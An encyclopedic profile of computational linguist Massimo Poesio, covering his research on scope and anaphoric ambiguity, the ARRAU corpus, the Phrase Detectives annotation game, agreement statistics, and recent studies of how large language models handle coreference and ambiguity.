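# Massimo Poesio: from anaphora research to activation steering

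## Career from Rochester to Utrecht

Massimo Poesio is a computational linguist who studies how people and computer programs interpret language, particularly how they work out what words such as "it" and "that" refer to. Poesio holds chairs in Computational Linguistics at Queen Mary University of London and in Natural Language Understanding at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Poesio's work includes ARRAU, a corpus of texts annotated with linguistic information, and Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players supply judgments about texts. In 2024 Poesio co-authored a preprint on activation steering, which changes the output of a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) by altering its internal values while it runs. On a Utrecht University staff page, Poesio uses the label "data-driven formal semanticist", meaning someone who states hypotheses about meaning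 in mathematical form and tests them using texts, behavioural experiments and brain recordings.

In the 1990s, the TRAINS project at the University of Rochester studied conversations about moving engines and boxcars between towns. Poesio's *Ambiguity* discusses a request that illustrates the problem behind much of this work. A speaker asks a listener to "hook up engine E3 to the boxcar at Elmira" and then to "send it to Corning". The word "it" is a case of anaphora, the use of an expression whose interpretation depends on something mentioned earlier. The earlier expression is called the antecedent. If the antecedent is "engine E3", the two expressions refer to the same thing. This relation is called coreference, which is also the usual name for the task of finding such expressions by computer. But the antecedent could equally well be "the boxcar at Elmira", and "it" might also refer to the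 engine and boxcar coupled together, for which the request has no single phrase.

The pronoun is therefore ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one distinct interpretation in its context. Poesio noticed that people disagree about such pronouns without finding them ambiguous. They might not notice the ambiguity because the engine and the boxcar travel together once coupled, so a listener can carry out the request without choosing between them. A listener who never chooses has left the interpretation underspecified, or partly undecided, instead of picking one reading or listing them all. Disagreement alone does not prove that this happens, though, since two people who give different answers may each have settled firmly on one reading.

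### The Rochester thesis

Poesio began by studying the interpretation of sentences about quantity rather than pronouns. Utrecht University's catalogue of professors dates the doctorate to 1 June 1994 and lists the thesis as *Discourse Interpretation and the Scope of Operators*. The degree was in computer science, according to both Poesio's own bibliography and a 2015 ESWC speaker's biography, *Massimo Poesio*. Neither mentions linguistics as a second field.

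An operator, in this usage, is a word such as "every", "most", "not" or "can", and its scope is the part of the sentence's meaning that it governs. Poesio (1991), in *Scope Ambiguity and Inference*, a technical report that grew out of the thesis proposal, starts from the sentence "Every male student dates an undergrad". If "every" has the wider scope, each student dates some undergraduate or other. If "an undergrad" has the wider scope, a single undergraduate is dating all of them. In logical notation the two readings are:

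- ∀x (male-student(x) → ∃y (undergrad(y) ∧ dates(x, y)))
- ∃y (undergrad(y) ∧ ∀x (male-student(x) → dates(x, y)))

Two operators can stand in two orders, three in six, and n in n!. Poesio borrows a sentence from Jerry Hobbs, another computational linguist, about how most politicians can fool most of the people on almost every issue. The full sentence has five quantified noun phrases, and so 5! = 120 readings, yet listeners don't seem to weigh 120 possibilities. The factorial is an upper limit, because grammar and logic exclude some orders. In a sentence about every man and the woman he married, for instance, the choice of woman depends on the man, so "the woman he married" cannot take scope over "every man".

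Natural language processing (NLP) systems of the period typically generated all the readings and then picked one by rules of thumb. Poesio objected that this took too much computation and ignored whatever came next in the conversation. If the speaker goes on to say "I met her yesterday", and "her" means the undergraduate, then there is one particular undergraduate, and a system that had not yet chosen a reading could infer this directly. The report therefore proposes that a program store the sentence in an unscoped form, with the quantifiers left where the grammar puts them, and reason from that form. Some conclusions don't depend on scope (on either reading, every male student dates somebody), and the program can postpone the others.

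Len Schubert and Jeff Pelletier introduced unscoped forms in 1982 as an engineering device for characterising possible readings without computing them. Poesio proposed that, in at least some cases, such an underspecified form may also be the final result of human interpretation. He recalls being among the first to suggest this.

An unscoped form needs a meaning of its own before anyone can say what follows from it, and Poesio had to retract his first account of that meaning. In the 1991 report, the form denoted the union of what its separate readings denoted, so a sentence with readings P and Q in effect meant "P or Q". Poesio calls this the "disjunction fallacy" in *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* (1996) and lists the 1991 proposal among the theories that commit it. Someone who says "They saw her duck" means either that they saw a woman lower herself or that they saw her bird,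 but does not mean that one or the other happened. In the revised theory, an underspecified expression stands for a set of senses, which the hearer narrows by defeasible reasoning, drawing conclusions that later information can overturn.

The evidence about people was the weaker part of the case. Psychologists had shown that readers interpret sentences incrementally, but they had hardly studied how this works for scope. In *Assigning a Semantic Scope to Operators* (1993), Poesio proposed that some scopes come to mind more readily than others because of how a hearer builds a model of the situation described. The thesis relied heavily on his own analysis of preferred scopes in the TRAINS dialogues and took the rest of its data from research on word meaning and anaphora. Anaphora was easier to test because researchers can ask people to identify the antecedent and count how often they choose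 the same one.

### Edinburgh and the study of "the"

Poesio began counting how expressions are used in texts at the University of Edinburgh, as an Advanced Research Fellow of the EPSRC, a British research council, from 1994 to 2001. Poesio wrote the main study with Renata Vieira, whose doctorate Poesio supervised. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* (1998) covers 1,412 definite descriptions, which are noun phrases that begin with "the", from 33 *Wall Street Journal* articles. The motive was practical, because public evaluations of language systems at the time scored each system against one standard annotation, a copy of the text marked up with human judgments. Such scoring makes sense only if different people would annotate the text in roughly the same way.

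In the first experiment two graduate students of linguistics sorted 1,040 descriptions into classes that depended partly on surface features, such as whether the phrase repeated the noun of its antecedent. For the second, Poesio and Vieira recruited three students with no linguistic training, from mathematics, geography and mechanical engineering, and gave them 464 descriptions in 14 articles. These annotators had to decide whether the thing described was

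- already mentioned in the text (coreferential),
- new but tied to something mentioned, like "the author" after "a book" (bridging),
- new to the text but presumably known to the average reader (larger situation), or
- new to both (unfamiliar).

For the first two classes they also had to mark the antecedent.

The measure of agreement was the kappa statistic, K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the observed rate of agreement and P(E) the rate that chance alone would produce. In the paper's worked example the annotators agree at a rate of 0.77 where chance would give 0.35, so K is 0.42 divided by 0.65, or about 0.65. By the convention that the study adopted, values above 0.8 show good reliability and values from 0.68 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. The first experiment reached 0.68, or 0.73 without the idioms. In the second, all three annotators chose the same class for only 283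 of the 464 descriptions, which is 61 per cent, and K depended a good deal on how fine a distinction the analysis demanded:

| Grouping of the descriptions in the second experiment | K |
|---|---|
| All four classes, leaving out cases marked as doubtful | 0.63 |
| Larger situation and unfamiliar merged | 0.68 |
| Coreferential against everything else | 0.76 |
| Bridging against everything else | 0.24 |

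The three annotators could tell fairly well whether an entity had been mentioned before. When all three called a description coreferential, they meant the same entity in 155 of 164 cases. But all three agreed that a description was bridging only seven times.

Poesio and Vieira found few outright errors and attributed much of the disagreement to overlap between the classes, so the missing 39 per cent should not be read as the share of ambiguous phrases. In an article about Argentina's debt, the three annotators put "the government of President Carlos Menem" into three different classes, and each choice is defensible even though it is clear which government the writer meant. The sample was also small, and K ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 across articles.

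A rarer kind of case bears more directly on underspecification. One article described asbestos dust in a factory that made paper for cigarette filters. The dust hung over parts of the factory even though fans ventilated "the area". One annotator took the antecedent to be the factory, another the parts of the factory just mentioned, and the third some dusty areas mentioned further back. The text doesn't settle which is right, and the writer apparently saw no need to. The case resembles the engine and boxcar example, but it comes from edited prose. It makes scoring a system against a single correct answer awkward, since two of the three careful readers would be marked wrong.

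Poesio pursued such cases from 1998 to 2000 with Uwe Reyle of the University of Stuttgart, in a project funded by the Royal Society. They returned to the TRAINS dialogues to look for interpretations that speakers and hearers leave open. With the psychologist Rosemary Stevenson, they later set out the Justified Sloppiness Hypothesis, which specifies when people will not find an ambiguous anaphoric expression faulty.

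### Essex, Trento and London

The available evidence does not establish the year of each move Poesio made after Edinburgh. Poesio was probably at the University of Essex by 2002, since Poesio's own online publication list includes an Essex technical note numbered TN-02-01. Poesio's students completed doctorates there in 2004, 2006 and 2007, and others completed theirs at the University of Trento between 2010 and 2012. A list of projects, *text mining and its applications*, includes LiveMemories, which the Province of Trento funded from 2006 to 2010, and work at Essex on reports of human rights abuses from 2014 to 2017. By 2015 ESWC was introducing Poesio as a professor at Essex who had also been professor of Digital Humanities at Trento. The most likely order is Essex, then Trento, then Essex again, but the two posts may have overlapped.

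The ARRAU project began in 2004, while Poesio was at Essex. At Trento's Center for Mind/Brain Sciences (CIMeC), he started the Language, Interaction and Computation laboratory, or CLIC. According to CIMeC's *computational modeling*, the group has built models of word meaning from how words are distributed in large collections of text.

At Trento, Poesio also worked with Yuan Tao and Andrew Anderson to collect brain data, a new kind of evidence about underspecification. The word "book" can mean a physical object, as in "I burned the book", or the information in it, as in "I memorized the book". Linguists call this logical polysemy, and many think such a word has one underspecified meaning that the context fills in, whereas "bank" has two meanings. The data suggested that people do process the two sorts of word differently. The finding concerns single words, so it supports the older claim about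 scope only indirectly.

Poesio moved to Queen Mary University of London in 2017, according to Academic Tree's *Massimo Poesio, Ph.D*. Users edit that site, so the year is less certain than the other dates. By then, the DALI project on disagreement about anaphora was under way, having grown out of Phrase Detectives.

### Utrecht and meaning variation

Poesio took up the Utrecht chair on 1 May 2023, as part of a programme to expand the Department of Information and Computing Sciences, and kept the London chair. Utrecht's catalogue lists no end date for the appointment. In May 2026, Queen Mary University of London's page *Professor Massimo Poesio* still described Poesio as Professor of Computational Linguistics, teaching a postgraduate course on neural networks.

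With the move came a grant, the first AiNed Fellowship, which the Dutch research council NWO funds. It pays for a project whose subject is wider than anaphora. Utrecht University's *Dealing with Meaning Variation in NLP* names three ways in which the meaning of an expression can vary:

- Subjective bias: one person finds a remark funny or offensive and another does not.
- Ambiguity: the context leaves open whom "he" refers to.
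- Vagueness: it is unclear which measurements, and which cut-off points, make the weather "mild" or a patient's condition "stable".

Poesio had distinguished ambiguity from vagueness long before, in the 1996 paper on the disjunction fallacy. It adopts a criterion from the semanticist Manfred Pinkal: an expression is ambiguous if people perceive the ways of making it precise as separate options, and vague if they perceive a continuous range. Subjective bias is neither, because two people can understand a remark in the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive. In practice, a clarifying question may settle who "he" refers to, but it will not settle what a social media company should do with a post that offends only some of its users.

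The plan divides the work among six doctoral projects, in three pairs with staggered starts. The first pair is theoretical. One project develops a mathematical treatment of vagueness, and the other examines whether statistical models can distinguish ambiguity and subjective bias from noise, such as an annotator's mistake. The second pair covers coreference and offensive language, the latter partly in Dutch. The last pair covers dialogue, where people may discover that they have understood each other differently and repair the misunderstanding. Related work has begun to appear, including a May 2026 conference paper by Li, Gatt and Poesio, listed in Queen Mary University of London's *Publications*, on misunderstandings in MapTask, a 1991 collection of recorded conversations.

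## The ARRAU corpus and the annotation of ambiguity

The asbestos example was noticed because three annotators happened to give three different answers. With so few annotators, other equally unclear phrases could easily have received the same answer from all three. In 2004 Poesio began a larger study at Essex, the ARRAU project, which the EPSRC funded until 2007. It concentrated on anaphora that other annotation schemes left out or limited to one answer. Poesio singles out references to abstract things such as plans and events, and pronouns that people interpret differently without finding them ambiguous.

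### Eighteen annotators, one dialogue

Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, asked 18 paid students at Essex, mostly undergraduates in psychology and linguistics, to annotate the same TRAINS dialogue. The students first had an hour's training on a shorter task of the same kind. The dialogue contained 151 markables, the stretches of text that annotators have to judge, which here meant every noun phrase except expressions of time. Each student gave each markable one of four labels:

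- "phrase" if it referred to something that an earlier phrase had mentioned,
- "segment" if it referred to a plan, event or fact that the speakers had discussed,
- "place" if it named one of the five railway stations, and
- "none" otherwise.

After choosing "phrase" or "segment", the student drew a pointer to the antecedent. Students were instructed to draw more than one pointer if the reference was ambiguous.

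Poesio and Artstein discarded three markables because of errors in the data, which left 72 in the first half of the dialogue and 76 in the second. At least 16 of the 18 students agreed on the label for 49 of the 72 in the first half. This makes the task look easier than it was, since 18 of the 49 were station names and only one referred to a plan, event or fact.

At least one student marked several antecedents for 15 of the 72 markables in the first half and 8 of the 76 in the second. In the first half, only 55 of the students' 1,296 judgments, or about 4 per cent, included several antecedents. Ten of those 55 were for "segment" references, where students often drew several pointers because more than one turn of the conversation had contributed to a plan, rather than because the reference was ambiguous.

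But students could also reveal an ambiguity without marking it, by choosing different readings. Poesio and Artstein call this implicit ambiguity. At one point the manager in the dialogue wants engine E2 to take a boxcar to Corning and load oranges, and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". Nine students marked the first "it" as ambiguous between the engine and the boxcar, while six chose only the engine and three chose only the boxcar.

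They concluded that researchers should look for the expressions that really are ambiguous, rather than treat every disagreement as a fault in the annotation scheme that better instructions would fix. They counted only 35 of the 1,296 judgments in the first half as careless, and attributed all other disagreement about identity to genuine ambiguity. That seems too strong, since they admit that the count was subjective, and a student who chose the engine may never have thought of the boxcar.

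### Measuring partial agreement

The kappa statistic was a poor fit for these data because it treats any two different answers as complete disagreement. One student may point from "it" to "engine E2" and another to a different "it" in between, although both mean the same engine. Rebecca Passonneau, another computational linguist, had proposed comparing whole chains instead, where a chain is the set of expressions that refer to the same thing. Poesio and Artstein adopted this proposal along with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that gives credit for partial agreement:

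α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two annotators' judgments of the same markable. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average distance between any two judgments in the data, whichever markables they concern. An α of 1 means complete agreement and an α of 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Passonneau set the distance between two chains at

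- 0 if they are identical,
- 1/3 if one contains the other,
- 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and
- 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose one annotator takes "it" to be the engine and another takes it to be the boxcar. Their chains, {engine, it} and {boxcar, it}, overlap but neither contains the other, so the distance between them is 2/3. A third annotator who marks both antecedents gets the chain {engine, boxcar, it}, which contains each of the others, so its distance from each is 1/3.

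If the chains held only these words, the observed disagreement on the tanker sentence would be 39/153, or about 0.25. The 18 students make 153 pairs. In 81 of these, one student marked the ambiguity and the other did not, which gives each pair a distance of 1/3. In another 18, one student chose the engine and the other the boxcar, which gives each pair a distance of 2/3. These distances add up to 39. If every difference counted as 1, the disagreement would be 99/153, or about 0.65.

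This is somewhat lenient, because two chains for the same markable always share that markable and so can never be a full 1 apart. If "it" is left out, the chains {engine} and {boxcar} have nothing in common. Poesio and Artstein calculated α with and without the markable, and also tried other distances and other methods of building the chains. For the first half of the dialogue, the results ran from 0.54 to 0.69, or from 0.42 to 0.58 without the station names. Only the highest result passes 0.68, the threshold for tentative conclusions in the earlier study of "the". Partial credit did not help much on immediate antecedents alone, where α was 0.66 and kappa was 0.63.

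### What the corpus covers

The project's lasting product is the ARRAU corpus. Its annotators mark every noun phrase, including those that refer to nothing and those for things the text mentions only once. OntoNotes, the corpus that most English coreference systems are trained on, omits both and concentrates on coreference. The examples below come from *The ARRAU 3.0 Corpus* (Poesio, Camilleri and colleagues, 2024) and *Annotating a broad range of anaphoric phenomena, in a variety of genres* (Uryupina, Artstein and colleagues, 2017).

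| What ARRAU annotates | Example | In OntoNotes? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-referring phrases | "This seems to be a busy place": "a busy place" describes something but introduces nothing new | No |
| Plurals with split antecedents | John meets Mary, and "they" go to the movies | No |
| Bridging | "John walked towards the house. The door was open." | No |
| Discourse deixis, or reference to something that no noun phrase introduced | After a plan to ship oranges to Elmira: "that takes another 2 hours" | Events only |
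| Explicit ambiguity | "This is dangerous", where "this" is either a television segment or the network's choice of what to put in it | No |

ARRAU's annotations are less dependable for some of these than for others. Bridging is the hardest to spot. In experiments for GNOME, an earlier corpus whose guidelines ARRAU adopted, annotators who marked a bridging reference agreed on the type of relation 95 per cent of the time. But each found only about a third of the cases, and all of them found the same case just 22 per cent of the time. A program that correctly finds a bridging reference the annotators missed will therefore be marked wrong.

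Researchers also disagree about what bridging is. Ina Rösiger, who took part in a 2018 competition using ARRAU, found that a method developed on another corpus did very badly on ARRAU. Rösiger and colleagues traced the problem to two different notions of bridging. "The door" after "the house" has a gap in its meaning, since it must be the door of something. "Dubrovnik" after "Croatia" is complete in itself, and a reader needs to know some geography to connect the two. They thought the second kind should not count as bridging. They also found that ARRAU's annotators had missed examples of both kinds. Poesio and colleagues kept both in the corpus but rewrote the guidelines to distinguish them.

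In discourse deixis, it is hard to say where the antecedent begins and ends. Artstein and Poesio (2006), in *Identifying reference to abstract objects in dialogue*, let 20 undergraduates mark any stretch of text as the antecedent. Ten marked a stretch for "that" in "that takes another 2 hours". Nine of them ended it at "Elmira", but they began it at four different words: "so", "we", "ship" and "one". For the 16 clearest cases, α was between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the distance measure. A rule that always picked text a fixed distance before the pronoun would account for much of this agreement. But it makes no practical difference whether the plan starts at "so" or at "ship", so the low figures partly reflect the students' freedom to choose where to start and stop. In the corpus itself, annotators choose from ready-made clauses.

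The same experiment showed a more robust difference between demonstrative pronouns ("this", "that", "those") and "it". At least three students gave an abstract antecedent to all but one of the demonstratives, but to only 2 of the 28 instances of "it".

### Releases, users and limits

Artstein directed most of the annotation for the first release at Essex, and a group at Trento produced the second. About two thirds of the markables in the current release come from *Wall Street Journal* articles. The rest come from the TRAINS dialogues, spoken narratives called the Pear Stories, medical leaflets, and texts about museum objects.

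| Release | Documents | Markables | Bridging references | Marked as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARRAU 1 (2008) | 264 | about 61,000 | – | – |
| ARRAU 2 (2013) | 552 | 99,582 | 5,512 | 250 |
| ARRAU 3 (2024) | 558 | 106,700 | 9,457 | 1,143 |

Between the second and third releases the texts hardly grew, yet the number of ambiguous markables more than quadrupled. The annotators had gone through the corpus again with ambiguity as one of their main concerns, so the count depends heavily on how carefully annotators look for it. The count is probably still too low, so using ARRAU to estimate how often English is ambiguous would give an underestimate. Based on the experiments with 18 students, Uryupina and colleagues estimated that at least 10 per cent of markables in the TRAINS dialogues are explicitly ambiguous and up to 40 per cent implicitly ambiguous. In ARRAU 3, only 413 of the 20,968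 markables in those dialogues, or 2 per cent, are marked as ambiguous. The comparison is loose, because one student in 18 was enough to make a markable count as explicitly ambiguous, whereas a few trained linguists annotated the corpus.

ARRAU's main users have been researchers who build anaphora resolution systems. The corpus supplied the data for a 2018 shared task, in which teams tested their systems on the same texts. Poesio and colleagues describe the task as the first to cover non-referring expressions, bridging and discourse deixis. Two more shared tasks, in 2021 and 2022, dealt with dialogue. Both relied on Universal Anaphora, an initiative that extended the standard file format and scoring program for coreference to cover these other phenomena.

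The competitions also exposed mistakes in the corpus. The guidelines had excluded "I" and "you" in the TRAINS dialogues from annotation, on the assumption that these words always meant one of the two speakers. But a speaker who asks "can you do things simultaneously here" is asking what the task allows, not what the listener can do. ARRAU 3 covers such uses. The annotators have not yet solved the problems caused by speakers who break off and correct themselves.

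Cost limits who can work with the corpus. The ISLRN registry entry, *The ARRAU Corpus of Anaphoric Information* (2014), lists a fee of 2,000 US dollars for anyone outside the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the corpus. Users of the second release also had to buy the original news texts and the larger set of TRAINS dialogues first. The parts without copyright restrictions are smaller and contain no news texts.

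### Large language models on the same problems

In 2025 Poesio and co-authors published three studies of how large language models (LLMs) handle coreference and ambiguity. The studies used open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

In *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to resolve coreference in two ways. In the first, the model reads a passage and answers a question about what a phrase refers to. Gan and colleagues also trained it to find later phrases that refer back to a given phrase and to identify phrases with no antecedent. They then compared the answers and kept the links that fitted together best. For Llama, this raised the Universal Anaphora score, out of 100, from 83.8 to 88.0 on news from the Penn Treebank and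 from 78.6 to 81.8 on TRAINS dialogues, though the TRAINS test used only four dialogues. The gain was only 0.2 on OntoNotes, which had far more training data.

In the second method, the model copies out a document and adds a number to each phrase, using the same number for phrases that refer to the same thing. But LLMs do not always copy correctly. Llama reproduced only 62.5 per cent of the TRAINS test documents exactly. Gan and colleagues solved this by asking for one number at a time, so that the model no longer had to copy anything. This removed the copying errors, but its effect on coreference was mixed. Llama improved on three of the four sets of texts, while Qwen got worse on three of the four. For both methods, Gan and colleagues supplied the correct list of phrases to resolve, which a real application would not have. The scoring also allowed only one right answer per phrase, so a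 high score doesn't show whether a model can handle ambiguity.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, returned to the example of the engine and the boxcar. They wrote or adapted 44 pairs of sentences in which someone attaches one object to another, or detaches it, and then does something to "it". Attaching an engine to a wagon makes a train, so "it" could refer to the engine, the wagon or the train. Poesio had earlier worked on experiments which found that human readers prefer to interpret "it" as the joined object.

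Dang and colleagues first tested which noun the models predicted after "sent the". After "attached", Qwen2.5-7B gave the joined object a probability of 0.191 and the likelier of the two parts 0.059. After "detached", the figures were 0.045 and 0.206. Aya-Expanse-8B showed the same reversal. Llama-3.1-8B still gave a part a slightly higher probability than the joined object after "attached", but the gap was much smaller than after "detached". A similar test with pronouns seemed to go against the human pattern, but its published figures for Aya and Llama repeat those from a different test, apparently by mistake, so the noun results are the safer evidence.

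Direct questions to Aya and Qwen gave less consistent results:

- When the prompt asked for every possible referent of "it", Aya consistently named just one of the parts. Qwen named both parts about half the time. Only about 11 per cent of answers included the joined object.
- When the prompt offered a list of choices, Aya picked the joined object in 37 per cent of the "attached" sentences and Qwen in 22 per cent. Both almost never chose "any of the above".
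- When the prompt asked whether "it" could mean the joined object, about 60 per cent of the answers were yes. But Aya said yes nearly as often after "detached", when there was no joined object left.
- When the prompt asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both models said yes every time. They also correctly called 97.7 per cent of unambiguous pronouns unambiguous.

The models could recognise the ambiguity when a prompt raised it, but rarely mentioned it otherwise. It is unclear whether people would do better. Dang and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and half of the Essex students gave only one antecedent for "it" in the tanker sentence even though they had been told to mark ambiguity.

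In conversation, a listener can also ask what an ambiguous expression refers to. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues from a version of the game Minecraft, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" where to put coloured blocks. They combined existing annotations of reference, which followed ARRAU's guidelines, with a separate annotation of the players' questions. The human builders asked many questions, mostly about the task, such as which colour to use, but none about the 16 expressions that could refer to more than one object or place in the game. Given the same conversations, Llama 3.3 70B generated relevant questions about five of these expressions. For example, when an architect wanted a tower on "the red end", it generated a question about which end that was. DeepSeek-R1 8B generated relevant questions about three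 expressions. The older Llama 2 13B did so for none, or for about three when the prompt included a worked example of step-by-step reasoning.

People may have good reason not to ask for clarification. A builder can put a block somewhere, say "like that?" and move it if the architect objects. This doesn't always save effort. One builder misunderstood "the previous one", put blocks in the wrong place and had to redo the work, whereas a model had asked which of two places was meant. But the models had been told to include a question whenever an instruction was potentially unclear, which partly explains why they asked. A single person judged which questions were relevant, and Madge and colleagues did not test whether asking them would have reduced mistakes.

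## Phrase Detectives and learning from disagreement

With 18 annotators on one dialogue, Poesio and Artstein could see how readers divided over a pronoun. Few projects can pay that many people to read the same text, and experts cost even more. Most of ARRAU had a single annotator, who could mark a phrase as ambiguous but not show how a larger group would divide over it. Poesio, Jon Chamberlain and Udo Kruschwitz tried to solve both problems with Phrase Detectives, an online game they built in the AnaWiki project, which the EPSRC funded from 2007 to 2009. It is a game-with-a-purpose, a kind of game that is expensive to build but cheap to run and whose players produce useful data as they play.

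Annotators in the 2005 experiment had often missed ambiguity even when told to look for it, so the designers of Phrase Detectives never ask players whether a phrase is ambiguous. Each player gives one reading, the designers keep all the answers, and any ambiguity should show up as disagreement. This requires several judgments per phrase. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that Poesio co-wrote, puts the minimum for anaphora at about five, and Phrase Detectives collects at least eight.

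### One phrase in the game

Most of the texts are Wikipedia articles or out-of-copyright fiction, including *Alice in Wonderland*. One sentence about Alice contains the words "when she thought it over afterwards, it occurred to her". Suppose the game highlights the second "it". In the first part of the game, Name the Culprit, a player can answer that the phrase

- refers to something already mentioned, in which case the player also selects its latest mention,
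- introduces something new,
- refers to nothing, like the "it" in "It's five o'clock", or
- states a property of something, like "a teacher" in "John is a teacher".

These choices come from a simplified version of the ARRAU scheme, without bridging or discourse deixis. One player might decide that "it" refers to nothing, while another links it to the earlier "it". In the game's second part, Detectives Conference, other players agree or disagree with each interpretation. A phrase is complete when at least eight players have annotated it and at least four have judged each interpretation.

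Players earn points for every answer, and more when others agree with them. The game has weekly and monthly leaderboards but no time limit. Rewarding agreement encourages care, though it might also tempt a player to give the obvious reading instead of an unusual one that is just as good.

Players wouldn't read an annotation manual first, so the game trains them as they play. Beginners work on texts that experts have already annotated and find out after each answer whether they were right. They move on to unfinished texts only when they are accurate enough, and the game still tests them from time to time. *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022) reports that 61,391 people had registered by October 2022, but only a little over 4,000 had passed the training stage.

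A further check uses the answers from Detectives Conference. The validation score of an interpretation is the number of players who chose it, plus the number who agreed with it, minus the number who disagreed. If three players chose an interpretation, one agreed and five disagreed, its score is −1, and a researcher can reasonably discard it.

### What the players produced

Poesio and the other designers had high hopes for this approach. Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues, in *Phrase Detectives*, suggested that collecting language data from large groups of people might change the field as much as the turn to statistics had. Two later releases of the corpus show how far the game got:

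| | 2019 release | 2022 release |
|---|---|---|
| People who had taken part or registered | 60,822 | 61,391 |
| Judgments collected by the game | 4.26 million | over 5.4 million |
| Documents in the corpus | 542 | 805 |
| Tokens (words and punctuation marks) | 408,153 | 1,378,503 |
| Markables | 107,971 | 383,558 |

*A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation* (Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2019) describes a release with an average of 20.6 judgments per markable, from only 1,958 players. Over the next three and a half years, the game gained more than a million judgments but hardly any new sign-ups, so it evidently depends on a small group of regulars.

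The corpus more than tripled in size between the two releases, mainly because the second includes long documents that the players had not finished annotating. The finished documents contain about 500,000 tokens. By 2022 the game was collecting slightly over 1,000 judgments a day, enough to complete only about 20 documents a year. Yu and colleagues calculated that at this rate the texts already in the game would take another 40 years, and a corpus of 10 million words would take 300. In the same paper, they also estimated from the number of judgments still missing that the existing texts would take only nine years. They think progress is slow partly because games built to collect linguistic data have not been very entertaining.

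### Combining the judgments

Researchers training a program on the corpus usually need one answer per phrase. The simplest method is a majority vote, but this treats a careless beginner and an experienced player as equally reliable. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had models that estimate each annotator's reliability. These models assume that the possible answers are the same for every item, but the possible antecedents of a phrase depend on the text it appears in.

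Paun, Chamberlain and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic Annotation Model for Crowdsourcing Coreference*, got around this by splitting each choice into yes-or-no decisions. If players have proposed two answers for a phrase, each player counts as having said yes to one and no to the other. The resulting mention-pair annotations model, or MPA, estimates two quantities for each player and each type of answer:

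- sensitivity (α), the probability of saying yes when the answer is right, and
- specificity (β), the probability of saying no when the answer is wrong.

If these are known, the odds that an answer is right are

odds = π / (1 − π) × (product of α / (1 − β) over players who said yes) × (product of (1 − α) / β over players who said no)

where π is the probability that an answer of this type is right before anyone has voted. In practice, nobody knows α and β in advance. The model estimates which answers are right, uses them to estimate how reliable the players are, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It doesn't need an expert's answers.

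Suppose that a story mentions "the wolf" and later "the beast". Player A links "the beast" to "the wolf", while players B and C both mark it as new. A majority vote makes it new, by two to one. But suppose also that A is good at finding antecedents, while B and C often miss them and choose "new" instead:

| | A | B and C (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for antecedents | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Specificity for antecedents | 0.95 | 0.9 |
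| Sensitivity for "new" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity for "new" | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With π set to 0.5 for both answers, the odds for "the wolf" are 0.9/0.05 × (0.6/0.9)² = 8, a probability of 0.89. The odds for "new" are 0.1/0.9 × (0.9/0.5)² = 0.36, a probability of 0.26. The model therefore chooses "the wolf". The votes of B and C carry little weight because both players choose "new" half the time when it is wrong. The two probabilities don't add up to 1 because the model assesses each answer separately. Two answers can therefore both be probable, which may indicate that the phrase is ambiguous.

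Paun and colleagues tested MPA on 45 documents that experts had also annotated. It matched the experts' answer for 91.4 per cent of markables, against 84.3 per cent for majority voting. In the 2019 release the figures were 92.2 and 82.9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from cases like the wolf. MPA recovered 87.3 per cent of the links to an antecedent and majority voting only 62.8 per cent, although majority voting's links were slightly more often correct. These comparisons treat the experts' single answer as correct, an assumption the game was meant to question.

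### How much of the disagreement is error?

The raw figures suggest an enormous amount of ambiguity, since players gave more than one interpretation to almost two thirds of the markables. Poesio and colleagues did not believe this and tried several ways of discounting error:

| Measure | Share of markables |
|---|---|
| Players gave more than one interpretation | 64.3% |
| At least two interpretations have a validation score above 0 | 47.3% |
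| Experts judged the phrase genuinely ambiguous (two stories only) | about 9% |
| MPA gives a probability above 0.5 to two interpretations or to none | 5.9% |

For the third measure, two experts went through *Little Red Cap* and *The Robber Bridegroom*, which together contain 865 markables. Players disagreed about 633 of these. The experts judged 80 of the 633 to be genuinely ambiguous and attributed another 91 to the interface or the annotation scheme. In *Little Red Cap*, for example, the software that picks out phrases had highlighted "most of all by her grandmother", which is not a noun phrase, so none of the available answers was right. The other 462 disagreements, or 73 per cent, had neither explanation.

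Nearly every markable in the two stories had at least one mistaken answer, which lends support to the view that disagreement is mostly annotator error. But the players were volunteers, and the proportions of error and ambiguity are different for trained annotators. In OntoNotes, annotators disagreed about roughly 20 per cent of markables. An analysis attributed 25 per cent of these disagreements to error, 31 per cent to ambiguity, and most of the rest to limitations of the annotation scheme. Ambiguity therefore affected 6 or 7 per cent of all markables, not far from the 9 per cent in the two stories.

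So error explains most of the disagreement among players, but both corpora have a fairly stable remainder that it does not explain. Its size is hard to estimate, because two fairy tales are a small sample and the experts had to judge for themselves what was genuinely ambiguous. Finding the ambiguous phrases automatically is even harder. MPA's total of 5.9 per cent looks plausible, but slightly more than half of the phrases it flagged were not ambiguous, and it detected only about 20 per cent of the genuine cases.

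### Disagreement as training data

The DALI project, which the European Research Council funded from 2016 to 2021, looked for ways to use the judgments without first reducing them to one answer. One way is to train a model on soft labels, which record how judgments are spread over the possible answers. If seven players mark a phrase as old (already mentioned) and three mark it as new, its soft label is 0.7 for old and 0.3 for new, whereas a conventional hard label would be "old".

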